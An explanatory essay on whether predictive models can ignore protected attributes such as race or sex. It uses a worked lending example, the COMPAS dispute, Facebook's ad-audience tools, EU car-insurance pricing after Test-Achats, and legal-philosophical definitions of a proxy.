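# Can a predictive model ignore a protected attribute when other features are correlated with it?

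## The question and the terms it needs

Banks, employers and courts use predictive models to estimate how likely a person is to default on a loan, do well in a job or commit another crime. A protected attribute is a fact about the person, such as race or sex, that legally and ethically should not count in these decisions. Stanford MSE 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a university course book, lists race, color, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability among the protected attributes in the United States, though the exact list depends on the statute. Researchers write the attribute as A.

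If a lender has its model disregard A in order to comply, the model's predictions may still track A. In the standard example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the lender's training data contain no racial labels, but a borrower's ZIP code strongly predicts repayment. Because American housing is segregated, a model that uses ZIP code rejects a disproportionate number of Black applicants, perhaps about as many as a model that used race would.

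Real credit scores show a similar pattern. American credit bureaus may not use race, income, address or age to compute a score. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for over 25 million people. The average score in 2020 was 719 for White Americans and 621 for Black Americans.

People disagree about whether a model like this has ignored race because they mean different things by "ignore", and the choice of meaning can change who gets the loan.

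### What a predictive model estimates

A predictive model learns from records of past cases, such as loans. Each record holds some features, written X (income, length of credit history, neighbourhood), and an outcome, written Y, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if the borrower repaid. For a new applicant, the ideal model gives the average of Y among people with the same recorded features. This average is written E[Y|X], the expected value of Y given X. Because Y is always 0 or 1, the average is the share of those people who defaulted. If 15 of every 100 defaulted, the forecast is 15 percent.

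The textbook chapter *Classification* describes E[Y|X] as "a statistical lookup table", with one entry for each combination of features. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so no lender has enough borrowers to fill in the whole table. Machine learning is a set of techniques for approximating the missing entries. The problem with protected attributes would remain even if the lender had the perfect table, so we can assume one.

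The table contains correlations. Two things are correlated when knowing one helps you guess the other. Causation is a stronger claim, because it means that changing the first would change the second. In a hypothetical example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, every borrower named Jamila in a bank's data happened to default. A model fitted to those data may use the name to predict default. The pattern might be an accident of a small sample, or it might be real and recur in new data because the name is correlated with race and race is correlated with repayment. Either way, the name doesn't cause the defaults, so legally changing it would not improve a borrower's finances.

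### A lender with two groups and two neighbourhoods

A small invented example makes the later arithmetic easy to check. A lender serves two groups of equal size, A=0 and A=1. It records one other feature, the neighbourhood Z, which is also 0 or 1. Of group 0, 20 percent live in neighbourhood 1; of group 1, 80 percent do. Everyone starts with a 5 percent risk of default. Membership of group 1 goes with another 10 points, and living in neighbourhood 1 with another 5:

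E[Y|A,Z] = 0.05 + 0.10·A + 0.05·Z

For 1,000 borrowers this gives the following lookup table.

| Group | Neighbourhood | Borrowers | Risk of default | Expected defaults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A=0 | Z=0 | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| A=0 | Z=1 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| A=1 | Z=0 | 100 | 15% | 15 |
| A=1 | Z=1 | 400 | 20% | 80 |

Group 0 has 30 defaults among 500 people, or 6 percent. Group 1 has 95 among 500, or 19 percent. The group term accounts for 10 points of the 13-point gap, and where people live accounts for the other 3. The share of people in neighbourhood 1 is 60 points higher in group 1, and the neighbourhood term is 5 points, so the contribution is 60 percent of 5, or 3 points.

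The 10 points reflect unrecorded causes of default that differ between the groups, such as savings, secure work, or relatives who can cover a missed payment. They do not reflect anything inherent in belonging to group 1. If the lender could record all of these causes, they would account for the 10 points, and A would add nothing to the forecast.

Decent evidence suggests that real gaps are at least partly like this. Bakker and colleagues found that by age 30, 73 percent of Black Americans had fallen 90 or more days behind on a debt within the previous four years, compared with 36 percent of White Americans. Differences in income and wealth account for at most 10 to 35 percent of the gaps they studied. The credit score of the borrower's parent, which no lender has on file, accounts for roughly a third. They also compared children whose families moved earlier and later, and estimated that childhood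 surroundings explain at least 52 percent of the differences between people from different hometowns. That estimate is not about race, and they call their evidence on the racial gap suggestive. Still, much of what separates these borrowers is not in an ordinary loan file.

If the 10 points were zero, a borrower's group would add no information about risk once the neighbourhood was known, so the best forecast would be the same with or without A. Disregarding A would then have an obvious meaning and would not reduce accuracy. Grading a mathematical proof is close to this case, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. Lending is harder because the 10 points are not zero.

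### Base rates and calibration

The 6 and 19 percent are base rates. A base rate is how common the outcome is within a group, before anyone looks at the other features.

A model is calibrated if its predicted frequencies match the actual ones, so that of the people scored at 15 percent, 15 percent default. Suppose the lender gives all 1,000 of its borrowers a score of 12.5 percent. Because 125 of them default, the score is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for telling borrowers apart. It is also wrong within each group, since 6 percent of borrowers in group 0 default and 19 percent in group 1 do. Calibration by group is a stricter standard that requires predicted and actual frequencies to match within each group. The four-row table above meets this standard because each row is correct by construction.

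Actual credit scores do not meet it. A credit score is not a percentage, but we can still check whether people with equal scores default equally often. Bakker and colleagues found that among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61 percent of Black borrowers and 47 percent of White borrowers fell delinquent over the next four years. So the 98-point gap in average scores understates the gap in later repayment. The company behind the score had earlier reported no such discrepancy, using ZIP codes to guess people's race. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and traced the disagreement mainly to the guessing.

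A model calibrated by group can also make very different mistakes in each group. Say the lender uses the four-row table and marks anyone at 15 percent or above as high-risk. It marks everyone in group 1, including the 405 people who will repay, and no one in group 0, even though 30 of them will default.

A similar dispute started the research field. In 2016 the news site ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending and that does not take race as an input. ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate for white defendants. But Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, computer scientists then showed that when base rates differ between groups, no tool can equalise both the meaning of a score and the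 error rates unless it predicts perfectly.

### When the recorded outcome is itself biased

All of this assumes that Y accurately measures the outcome of interest, but often it doesn't. A court wants to know who will commit a crime, but the available records show arrests, which depend on where the police look as well as who offends. If officers watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will be arrested more often for the same conduct. A model that forecasts arrests with perfect calibration will then overstate how likely those residents are to commit crimes.

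Sometimes the outcome is an earlier human judgement. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, using its past admissions decisions as the examples to match. The people who made those decisions had apparently been biased against women and applicants with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced the bias.

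Choosing what to predict can matter as much as recording it accurately. An employer might define a good employee as one who is rarely late. If poorer people live further from work and get stuck in traffic more often, that definition counts against them even when they do the job better. Loan default can also be a less clear target than it looks, because "delinquency" in the American credit data most often means an unpaid phone, television, electricity or gas bill that has gone to a collector, and next most often a medical bill.

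Accurate records may still describe the results of injustice. If past discrimination left one group with less wealth, a correct forecast of loan default will reflect that. Some philosophers argue that a bank that acts on the forecast compounds the original wrong.

None of the ways of ignoring an attribute fixes a bad Y, because they all take the recorded outcome as their target and differ only in how they let A affect the forecast. When people can't agree on an adequate target, *Classification* suggests that the right response may be to stop using this kind of model for that purpose.

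### Different treatment and unequal results

A lender can treat people differently because of A, or its decisions can have unequal results across groups. American lawyers call the first disparate treatment and the second disparate impact, and either can occur without the other.

If the lender approves everyone in neighbourhood 0 and refuses everyone in neighbourhood 1, it approves 80 percent of group 0 and 20 percent of group 1, even though it applies the same rule to everyone and the rule never mentions A. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) gives a common numerical test for disparate impact, the "80% rule", under which the lower approval rate should be at least 80 percent of the higher one. Here it is 25 percent, so the lender fails the test.

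Alternatively, the lender could rank each group separately and approve the safest half of each. The approval rates would then be equal, but the lender would accept some members of group 1 with a 20 percent risk and turn down members of group 0 with a 5 percent risk, and only their group could explain the difference.

The reach of American lending law beyond the first kind of case is currently in dispute. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had recognised disparate impact through an "effects test" since 1977. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule amending those provisions. The rule took effect on July 21 and, according to NCLC, removes the test altogether. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on October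 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from NCLC, which represents them. Theirs was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the association's complaint that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices. The lender who approves the safest half of each group is an extreme example of one making such choices.

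### Six things "ignore" can mean

A lender that sets out to ignore A could do any of the following.

1. Delete the attribute, so that the model neither trains on it nor uses it afterwards; the result is a blind model, and researchers call the policy fairness through unawareness.
2. Delete its proxies as well, meaning the features that stand in for A, for which *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) offers ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as candidates.
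3. Average it out, by training the model with A and then setting A's contribution to the same value for every applicant.
4. Make the scores independent of A, so that they have the same distribution in both groups and nobody could guess an applicant's group from the score.
5. Require that each applicant get the same decision that he or she would have got as a member of the other group, a condition that Bian and You list under the name counterfactual fairness.
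6. Instruct the model, if it is a language model, by writing in the prompt that A must not affect the answer.

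## Deleting the attribute from the data

The lender's simplest option is the blind model, which doesn't use A in training or in use. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines the matching standard of fairness, which a system meets if it makes no explicit use of protected attributes.

After deleting A from the data, the lender has to train the model again, and the weights on the other features can change. Deletion can therefore do more than remove A's contribution, which is often all that people who ask for it expect.

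### How the weight on the neighbourhood changes

In the lender's four-row table, living in neighbourhood 1 adds 5 points of risk and belonging to group 1 adds 10. Without the group column, only two rows are left. In neighbourhood 0, 35 of 500 borrowers default, or 7 percent. In neighbourhood 1, 90 of 500 default, or 18 percent. So the blind model is:

E[Y|Z] = 0.07 + 0.11·Z

The weight on the neighbourhood has risen from 5 points to 11, although nobody's risk has changed. In neighbourhood 1, 80 percent of borrowers belong to group 1, so the group's 10 points average out to 8 per borrower. In neighbourhood 0, only 20 percent do, so the average is 2. The 6-point difference accounts for the increase in the neighbourhood's weight. This is the proxy effect, the part of a feature's weight in a blind model that comes from its correlation with the missing attribute.

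The same steps work for any linear model. Write the full forecast as a + bA + cZ. When the lender doesn't know A, the best it can do is replace A with its average among people who have the same Z. Call that average e + dZ, where d is the slope of A on Z, meaning how much the share of group 1 rises when Z goes from 0 to 1. Then:

E[Y|Z] = a + b(e + dZ) + cZ = (a + be) + (c + bd)Z

Deleting the attribute changes the weight on Z from c to c + bd. In the example, b is 0.10 and d is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, so the weight rises by 0.06. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi, 2018) treats it as the source of proxying in machine learning.

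Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, simulated insurance claims using three variables, two of which were correlated with each other. When they dropped one of the correlated variables, the weight on the other rose from 4.04 to 5.24, while the weight on the third rose only from 3.04 to 3.09.

### Who gains and who loses

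| Group | Neighbourhood | Borrowers | Risk of default | Blind forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A=0 | Z=0 | 400 | 5% | 7% |
| A=0 | Z=1 | 100 | 10% | 18% |
| A=1 | Z=0 | 100 | 15% | 7% |
| A=1 | Z=1 | 400 | 20% | 18% |

The average blind forecast is 9.2 percent for group 0 and 15.8 percent for group 1, so deleting the attribute cuts the gap between the groups from 13 points to 6.6. The neighbourhood's own 5-point weight accounts for 3 of the remaining points, as it did before the deletion, and the proxy effect accounts for the other 3.6.

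The forecast most overstates the risk of group 0 members who live in neighbourhood 1. Their risk is 10 percent, but their forecast is 18 percent because most of their neighbours belong to group 1. The forecast understates the risk of group 1 members who live in neighbourhood 0, at 7 percent instead of 15. With the attribute deleted, a lender that refuses everyone with a forecast of 15 percent or above turns down 400 members of group 1 and 100 members of group 0, instead of all of group 1.

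In this example, 3.6 of the 10 points of the group's direct effect come back through Z. That is 36 percent, the square of the 0.6 correlation between A and Z. The share equals the squared correlation in any linear model with one remaining feature. With many features, it is the proportion of the variation in A that those features jointly explain. Aseervatham and colleagues varied the correlation in their simulation and found a similar pattern, with nothing coming back at a correlation of zero and about 30 percent at 0.6. If the remaining features reveal A exactly, the blind model can reproduce the full model's forecasts, so deleting A achieves nothing.

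### Why this is not a malfunction

If the lender knows only that someone lives in neighbourhood 1, then 18 percent is the right forecast, because 18 percent of those people default. If the lender averaged A out, it would keep the original 5-point weight and forecast 10 percent for neighbourhood 0 and 15 percent for neighbourhood 1. It would still expect the correct total of 125 defaults, but it would overstate the risk in neighbourhood 0 by 3 percentage points and understate it in neighbourhood 1 by 3. Ghili and colleagues concede that every method that removes proxying, including their own, gives up calibration. The proxy effect is part of an accurate forecast of default given the neighbourhood, so the lender can't remove it by fixing a bug or making that forecast more accurate.

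The blind model fails the stricter standard of calibration by group. Its forecasts add up to 46 defaults in group 0, where 30 people default, and 79 in group 1, where 95 do. If a lender sets interest rates from these forecasts, group 0 subsidises group 1.

### When deletion is enough

The proxy effect is b times d, so it vanishes when either is zero.

If b is zero, this is the easy case described earlier, in which deleting the attribute does not reduce accuracy. Researchers call it conditional independence: among people who share a given feature (here, the neighbourhood), the attribute adds no information. A 3-point gap between the groups remains because group 1 lives mostly in the riskier neighbourhood.

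If d is zero, the neighbourhood carries no information about the group. For example, half of each group might live in each neighbourhood. The blind forecasts are then 10 and 15 percent, so the weight on the neighbourhood stays at 5 points and the gap between the groups' average forecasts disappears. But this time deletion makes the forecasts less accurate, because the 10-point difference between the groups was real and nothing else in the file can account for it.

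The condition on d gets harder to satisfy as features are added to the file. In a linear model, it is enough that each remaining feature is uncorrelated with A. A more flexible model can use combinations of features, so the condition also requires that no combination predicts A.

### Identical files, identical scores

The best argument for the blind model is that two applicants with identical files get identical scores, whatever their groups. The full table gives two residents of neighbourhood 1 from different groups forecasts of 10 and 20 percent. Ghili and colleagues call this explicit discrimination, and some people think avoiding it is all "ignore" can reasonably mean. The rule is clear and fairly easy to check. It also lets a lender operate without collecting anyone's race or sex, which matters where privacy law restricts such data.

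However, the rule doesn't limit how much each item in the file can count. The weight is 11 points rather than 5 only because of where the two groups live. If they spread out evenly, it would fall to 5 even if no borrower became safer. A borrower's score therefore still depends on the neighbours' groups, though not on the borrower's own.

Ghili and colleagues call this latent discrimination and propose a test for it. They compare two people from the same group, so that group membership can't justify any difference between them, and check whether the blind model reverses the full model's ranking. Suppose the lender also records missed payments, which add 8 points to the risks in the table and are equally common everywhere. Two members of group 0 apply. One lives in neighbourhood 1 and has never missed a payment, so their risk is 10 percent. The other lives in neighbourhood 0 and has missed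 one payment, so their risk is 13 percent. The blind model gives them risks of 18 and 15 percent, which wrongly ranks the safer applicant as riskier.

A defender of the blind model can answer that the lender has no way of knowing this, and that the first applicant is the worse risk given the information the lender may use. That is correct, but it means the rule restricts what information goes into the file without addressing why that information matters. Someone told that race played no part in a decision would probably expect more than that.

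### Facebook's Special Ad Audiences

Facebook once offered the same tool with and without protected attributes, which allowed an unusually clean comparison. The original, Lookalike Audiences, takes a list of people from an advertiser, such as its customers, and finds other users who resemble them. In 2019, to settle a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance and others, Facebook introduced a second version, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, job and credit ads. This version did not consider age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, interests or ZIP code, a list that includes some likely proxies as well as protected attributes.

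Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave both versions the same lists and compared the resulting audiences. To study gender, they drew seven lists of 10,000 people from New York voter records, ranging from all women to all men. They showed each resulting audience the same ad for Google's search engine and used Facebook's own figures on who saw it.

From the all-women list, the original tool reached an audience that was 96.1 percent women, and the version without gender reached one that was 91.2 percent women. From the all-men list, the audience was over 99 percent men with the original tool and over 95 percent men with the version without gender. From a list split evenly between men and women, the original tool reached an audience that was about 30 percent women. If deleting gender had removed the skew, the version without gender should have reached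 an audience close to 30 percent women from the all-women list.

Race was harder to measure, because Facebook doesn't report it. Sapiezynski and colleagues used North Carolina voter records, in which people state their race, and estimated how many voters from large Black and white reference lists ended up in each audience. Starting from a list of Black voters, they got these results:

| Tool | Share of Black reference list included | Share of white reference list included |
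| --- | --- | --- |
| Lookalike Audiences | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Special Ad Audiences | 62.3% | 12.3% |

Here the skew was slightly larger after deletion. The evidence is weaker for race than for gender because most people in these audiences were not on the reference lists, so their race is unknown. A separate audit, *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*, also found racial skew in both tools, according to a summary by the Social Science Research Council.

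A list made up only of women is an extreme test. The tool's task is to find people who resemble the list, so gender is almost the same as the outcome, and b is about as large as it could be. Gender is not that closely tied to loan default. A more realistic trial used a list of Facebook's own employees, as if the company were advertising jobs to people similar to its staff. The ad's audience was 88 percent men, compared with 54 percent for a list of random Americans. It was also more male than Facebook's workforce, which the company reported at the time was 63 percent men. This was one trial with one employer, and Facebook's separate system for deciding who sees an ad may have contributed to the result.

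Sapiezynski and colleagues don't think Facebook built the tool incorrectly, and the arithmetic supports their view. Large machine-learning systems can have thousands or millions of features for each person. Together, those features can explain most of the variation in gender, and when they do, a model trained without gender still reproduces most of gender's direct effect.

In June 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, agreed to stop using the tool for housing ads by the end of the year and to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*. In its complaint, the government treated the two versions as one tool and alleged that the algorithm did use race, religion and sex, so the case was not only about proxies. Meta also announced that it would drop the tool for job and credit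 ads (Austin, 2022, *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness*).

Meta's replacement measures the attributes instead of deleting them. It compares the people who see an ad with everyone eligible to see it, by age, gender and estimated race or ethnicity, and is designed to make the two groups match. The US Department of Justice later said a court would oversee the new system until June 27, 2026.

### Car insurance after the Test-Achats ruling

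Insurers in the European Union used to charge young women less than young men for car insurance. In March 2011 the EU Court of Justice ruled against pricing by sex in a case brought by Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association. According to EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, insurers have been barred since December 21, 2012, from using gender to calculate individual premiums in new contracts.

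*Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) writes this requirement, the identical-files rule, as π(x, man) = π(x, woman), where π is the premium and x is everything else in the file. EU guidelines still let insurers use genuine risk factors correlated with gender, such as engine power, so the law in effect requires a model that is blind to gender but tolerates the proxy effect.

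Insurers seem to obey the rule. *Testing software for non-discrimination* (2025) reports an audit of Italian car insurance that compared pairs of quotes differing only in the driver's gender. The two prices were within €5 of each other in 89 percent of pairs, and the median difference was zero. A model that doesn't use gender would always pass this test, so the audit can't show how much of the old price difference remains because of other features.

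Aseervatham and colleagues tried to measure that by working out how each feature affected the price in about 36,000 contracts from one German insurer in 2011, before the ban. Men aged 21 to 25 paid €129 more than comparable women. The researchers then refitted the price formula without gender and compared the result with the economists Pope and Sydnor's benchmark, which averages gender out.

For middle-aged drivers the two sets of prices were almost identical, so the proxy effect was tiny. It was noticeable for young and old drivers and largest for young women, who would keep part of their former discount. One likely reason is that women aged 21 to 25 drove much less powerful cars than men of that age, averaging 59 kilowatts against 78. But the correlation between gender and engine power in that age group was only 0.31, which means gender explained only about a tenth of the variance in engine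 power, so a small effect is to be expected. An insurer could easily strengthen the proxy effect by letting the weight on engine power and other features vary with age.

These prices are simulated on the assumption that the insurer's 2011 formula tracked risk well. Aseervatham and colleagues also note that removing gender barely reduced the formula's accuracy, and they suggest that other features were substituting for it. This explanation is less convincing, because gender made little difference to most drivers' prices even when the formula included it.

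Prices after the ban are harder to interpret. In Britain, men paid an average of £592 and women £494 in January 2013, according to Comparethemarket figures in lovemoney's *EU Gender Directive*. By summer 2017 the averages were £821 and £649, so the gap had grown from 20 to 27 percent. Another comparison site, Confused.com, put the gap at only £27 just after the ban and £101 four years later, according to Ledger Insights.

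A gap in average prices doesn't show that insurers found a way around the ruling. Men may drive more powerful cars or cover more miles, and an insurer can charge for both without any proxy effect, just as 3 points of the lender's gap come from the neighbourhood's own weight. *The Use of Gender in Pricing Insurance Policies* (2019), a review by HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, found it highly unlikely that insurers were still pricing by gender. It also concluded that final prices could not show whether the ban had worked, because insurers had since found new ways to measure risk, such as devices that monitor how people drive.

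Job titles are a more plausible proxy for gender. *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (2016) cites a report by Stephen McDonald to the Royal Economic Society, which found that civil engineers paid 13 percent more than average for car insurance and dental nurses 10 percent less. Most civil engineers are men and most dental nurses are women. Establishing a proxy effect would also require evidence that insurers gave occupation more weight when they stopped using gender, which these two figures don't provide.

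### When deletion hurts the group it should protect

Deleting the attribute removes the direct effect of group membership, except for the share that correlated features still carry. In the lender example, the direct effect counted against group 1, so removing most of it helped that group. Deletion harms a group when the direct effect counts in its favour.

Suppose that members of group 1 are 4 percentage points less risky than their neighbours in group 0, instead of 10 points riskier, and the rest of the example is unchanged. Their average risk is then 5 percent, compared with 6 percent for group 0, even though more of them live in the riskier neighbourhood. The blind model forecasts 4.2 percent in neighbourhood 0 and 6.8 percent in neighbourhood 1. Its forecasts average about 6.3 percent for group 1 and about 4.7 percent for group 0, so the safer group looks riskier.

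In *Ignorance isn't bliss*, an article for the research organisation Gradient Institute, Reid and O'Callaghan demonstrate the same reversal in hiring. They use invented data on job applicants, about a third of whom are women. The model uses gender and experience to predict who will be hired. In these data, women tend to have less experience than equally suitable men, so the full model compensates by giving a negative weight to being male.

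With gender included, women made up 27 percent of the people the model selected. After Reid and O'Callaghan deleted gender and retrained the model, that figure fell to 17 percent, and accuracy fell from 77 to 74 percent. Without gender, the model could not distinguish a suitable woman with modest experience from a less suitable man with the same experience, so it rejected good female candidates and selected weaker male ones.

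Reid and O'Callaghan designed their data, so their result shows that deletion can backfire but not how often it does. Car insurance provides a real case of a group losing an advantage. Before the ban, HM Treasury forecast that young women's premiums could rise by up to 25 percent. The actual increase seems to have been much smaller. Newcastle University (2016) cites a GoCompare study of 7 million quotes, which found that premiums fell by £146 overall in the first year and rose only for women aged 17 to 20, by £9. The ban should help older women, because in the German data women aged 71 to 75 had been paying about €37 more than comparable men.

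To find out whether deleting a protected attribute will help or hurt a group, a lender has to compare each group's forecasts from models trained with and without the attribute. It needs data on the attribute to make that comparison.

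## What makes a feature a proxy

A blind model can still track the protected attribute through other features, so a lender might try to delete those features too. To do that, the lender needs a rule for deciding which features are proxies. Correlation with the attribute is too broad a rule, because most features in a large dataset are at least slightly correlated with race or sex, including relevant ones such as income.

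Lawyers and philosophers have proposed narrower definitions. In the draft paper *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, University of Virginia legal scholar Hellman (2025) sorts them into statistical, explanatory and intentional definitions and tests each on two invented cases. In one, a life insurer is barred from using genetic information, but its model uses applicants' membership in a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. In the other, a lender's model uses ZIP codes but not race. Many people would call both features proxies, but none of the three definitions, as Hellman states them, covers both.

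### Features that predict through the attribute

The statistical definition comes from Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*. As Hellman reads it, a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it is correlated with the attribute. One can test this by adding the attribute to the model and checking whether the feature still improves the prediction. Once the insurer knows an applicant's genetic risk, knowing whether they belong to the support group doesn't improve its prediction, so membership is a proxy. A ZIP code is not a proxy on this definition, because it is also correlated with wealth and income and so still helps to predict repayment once the lender knows the borrower's race.

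Prince and Schwarcz's own wording is looser, requiring that the feature's usefulness derive "at least in part" from its link with the attribute. In the lender example, the neighbourhood's weight falls from 11 points in the blind model to 5 once the group is included. The neighbourhood is a proxy under the "in part" standard, because 6 of its points came from the group, but not under the "only" standard, because 5 points remain. Hellman's objection about ZIP codes therefore works only against the stricter version.

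The looser version is far too broad. When group membership helps predict default, almost any feature correlated with the group will get some of its weight from that correlation. A lender that deleted every such feature could have almost none left.

Under both versions, whether a feature is a proxy also depends on what else the lender records. If the lender recorded all the causes of default behind the group's 10 points, the neighbourhood would stop being a proxy, even if the two groups still lived apart. Prince and Schwarcz seem to accept this, since they are concerned with attributes whose predictive power the model can't capture more directly from other data, and they list collecting more data as one remedy.

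The definition can distinguish a proxy for race from a feature that is merely correlated with race, as their original version of the Facebook case shows. The group in that version campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. An insurer that charges the group's members more may well harm African Americans disproportionately. But membership would probably predict claims just as well in a model that included race, so it is a proxy for genetic risk and not for race. A simple check for correlation would have flagged it as a proxy for both.

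### Features linked to the attribute by past discrimination

According to Hellman, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson holds that a feature is a proxy when it picks out the people it does because of a chain of causes that began with discrimination against the protected group. ZIP codes plausibly qualify, since past discrimination helps to explain why Black and white Americans live in different places. Membership in the support group probably doesn't, since people with a genetic disease would find comfort in each other's company even in a society that had never discriminated against them.

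On Johnson's account, a feature can be a proxy for an attribute even if the two are no longer correlated. Suppose a bank still refuses loans in a district that its founders avoided because Black families lived there, and the residents have since changed. The district no longer predicts anyone's race, so it would not count as a proxy under a statistical definition, but on Johnson's account the bank is still using one.

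Johnson calls the theory explanatory. Hellman prefers "historical", because all three kinds of definition explain why a feature picks out certain people, but only this one explains it through history. In practice, the historical definition is much harder to apply than the statistical one, because a lender can check a correlation in its own records but can't tell from them how the correlation arose.

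### Features chosen in order to select the group

In the 1970s Massachusetts gave veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs. Because the armed forces excluded women from most positions, 97.7 percent of veterans were men. In *Feeney* (1979) the US Supreme Court held that the preference would count as sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted it "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it. Under this test, veteran status is a proxy for sex only if the legislature chose it in order to select men.

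Neither of Hellman's two cases involves a proxy on this definition, because nobody chose the support group or the ZIP code for its link to the attribute. The definition also excludes nearly every feature used in machine learning. A model has no intentions, so on this definition it can't use a proxy for race unless a person designs it to find stand-ins for race.

*Feeney* requires the intention, but American courts have not settled whether the intention is enough. Suppose a university prefers applicants whose parents didn't go to college, partly to admit more Black and Latino students. It has chosen the feature for its correlation with race, but legal scholars disagree about whether that is unlawful.

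| Definition of a proxy | Support group, for genetic risk | ZIP code, for race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlated with the attribute | Yes | Yes |
| Predicts only through the attribute | Yes | No |
| Predicts partly through the attribute | Yes | Yes |
| Linked to it by past discrimination | Probably not | Yes |
| Chosen in order to select the group | No | No |

The two definitions that cover both cases are also the two that would cover most of a lender's file.

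### Why the definition depends on a theory of discrimination

Hellman argues that choosing between these definitions requires first saying what discrimination is and why the law protects certain attributes.

1. "Proxy" has a descriptive sense and a normative one. In the descriptive sense, it means that a feature has some particular connection with an attribute. In the normative sense, it means that we should judge a decision based on the feature as strictly as a decision based on the attribute. Such a decision might still turn out to be justified.
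2. No descriptive definition is the correct one. People use the word for statistical, historical and intentional connections, and there is no further fact about what a proxy really is.
3. People who ask whether a ZIP code is a proxy for race mostly care about the normative sense. They want to know what to do about the ZIP code.
4. What counts as a proxy in the normative sense depends on the activity. If Sarah can't attend a club meeting and authorises Paul to vote for her, Paul is her proxy. If the club's rules let its president pick someone to vote in Sarah's place, the rules may call that person a proxy, but nobody should treat the vote as Sarah's, because the point of voting is to make one's own choice.
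5. So what counts as a proxy in discrimination depends on what discrimination is and on the point of forbidding it.

To discriminate against someone is to treat them worse because of some attribute, but "because" is ambiguous. Suppose Jack is deciding whether to hire Jane, who is white, or Jamal, who is Black. Jack sincerely thinks race is irrelevant, but he unconsciously rates Jamal as less qualified because Jamal is Black, and he hires Jane. On what the philosopher Lily Hu calls the reasons view, Jack did not discriminate by race, because race was not one of the reasons he acted on, but on the causes view he did, because Jamal's race caused the low rating.

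Anyone who holds the reasons view must accept the intentional definition, and must therefore conclude that machine-learning models almost never use proxies. They can avoid this conclusion only by arguing that some computations are enough like acting for a reason. The causes view is compatible with all three kinds of definition, so someone who holds it still has to ask why the law protects the attribute to choose among them.

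Prince and Schwarcz list several possible reasons for protecting an attribute, including sharing risk across society, not deterring people from valuable activities, and undoing the effects of past discrimination. If the law protects genetic information so that people won't be afraid to take a test or seek support, an insurer that charges members of the support group more defeats that purpose, even though the group has no history of discrimination behind it. But if the law protects race to undo past discrimination, the history behind ZIP codes matters a great deal. The right definition of a proxy may therefore depend on the attribute, and Johnson's could work for race even though it fails for the support group.

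Hellman holds the causes view and thinks the law protects race and sex because treating people differently on those grounds is especially likely to demean them. On this view, a feature is a proxy if the attribute is among its causes and decisions based on the feature express something similar to what decisions based on the attribute express. A hiring model that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, therefore uses a proxy for sex, because excluding them expresses much the same thing as excluding women. ZIP codes are a less clear case, but they are plausibly a proxy for race because people associate refusing loans by area with race. The preference for students whose parents didn't go to college isn't a proxy for race, even if the university adopted it for its racial effect, because it is much less likely to demean anyone than a racial preference.

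This view is awkward for machine learning. An obscure combination of a thousand features means nothing to anyone, so it would rarely count as a proxy, however accurately it predicted a person's race.

Step 2 of the argument is the most open to challenge. Johnson thinks that one descriptive definition is better than the others. To find it, Johnson considers cases that seem morally dubious, assuming that these involve a robust connection to the protected group. Hellman replies that a definition chosen this way may actually be normative.

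That reply isn't decisive, because moral unease could be evidence of a connection that exists whether or not anyone minds it, just as a bad smell is good evidence of the bacteria that spoil milk. But we can check the milk under a microscope, whereas Johnson seems to have no independent way to check for proxies. Until someone finds one, Hellman is probably right that the hard cases depend on prior views about discrimination.

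The argument need not stop an audit, because an auditor can choose a descriptive definition of a proxy, measure what it covers, and leave the normative question to someone else.

### A definition for auditing a model

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes software that searches a model's calculations for proxy use, defined as any intermediate step that is both strongly associated with the protected attribute and able to change the output. A person then decides whether each instance is acceptable. In the United States, for example, hairstyle does not count as a proxy even when it is highly correlated with race, because people choose it. Business necessity can excuse other uses.

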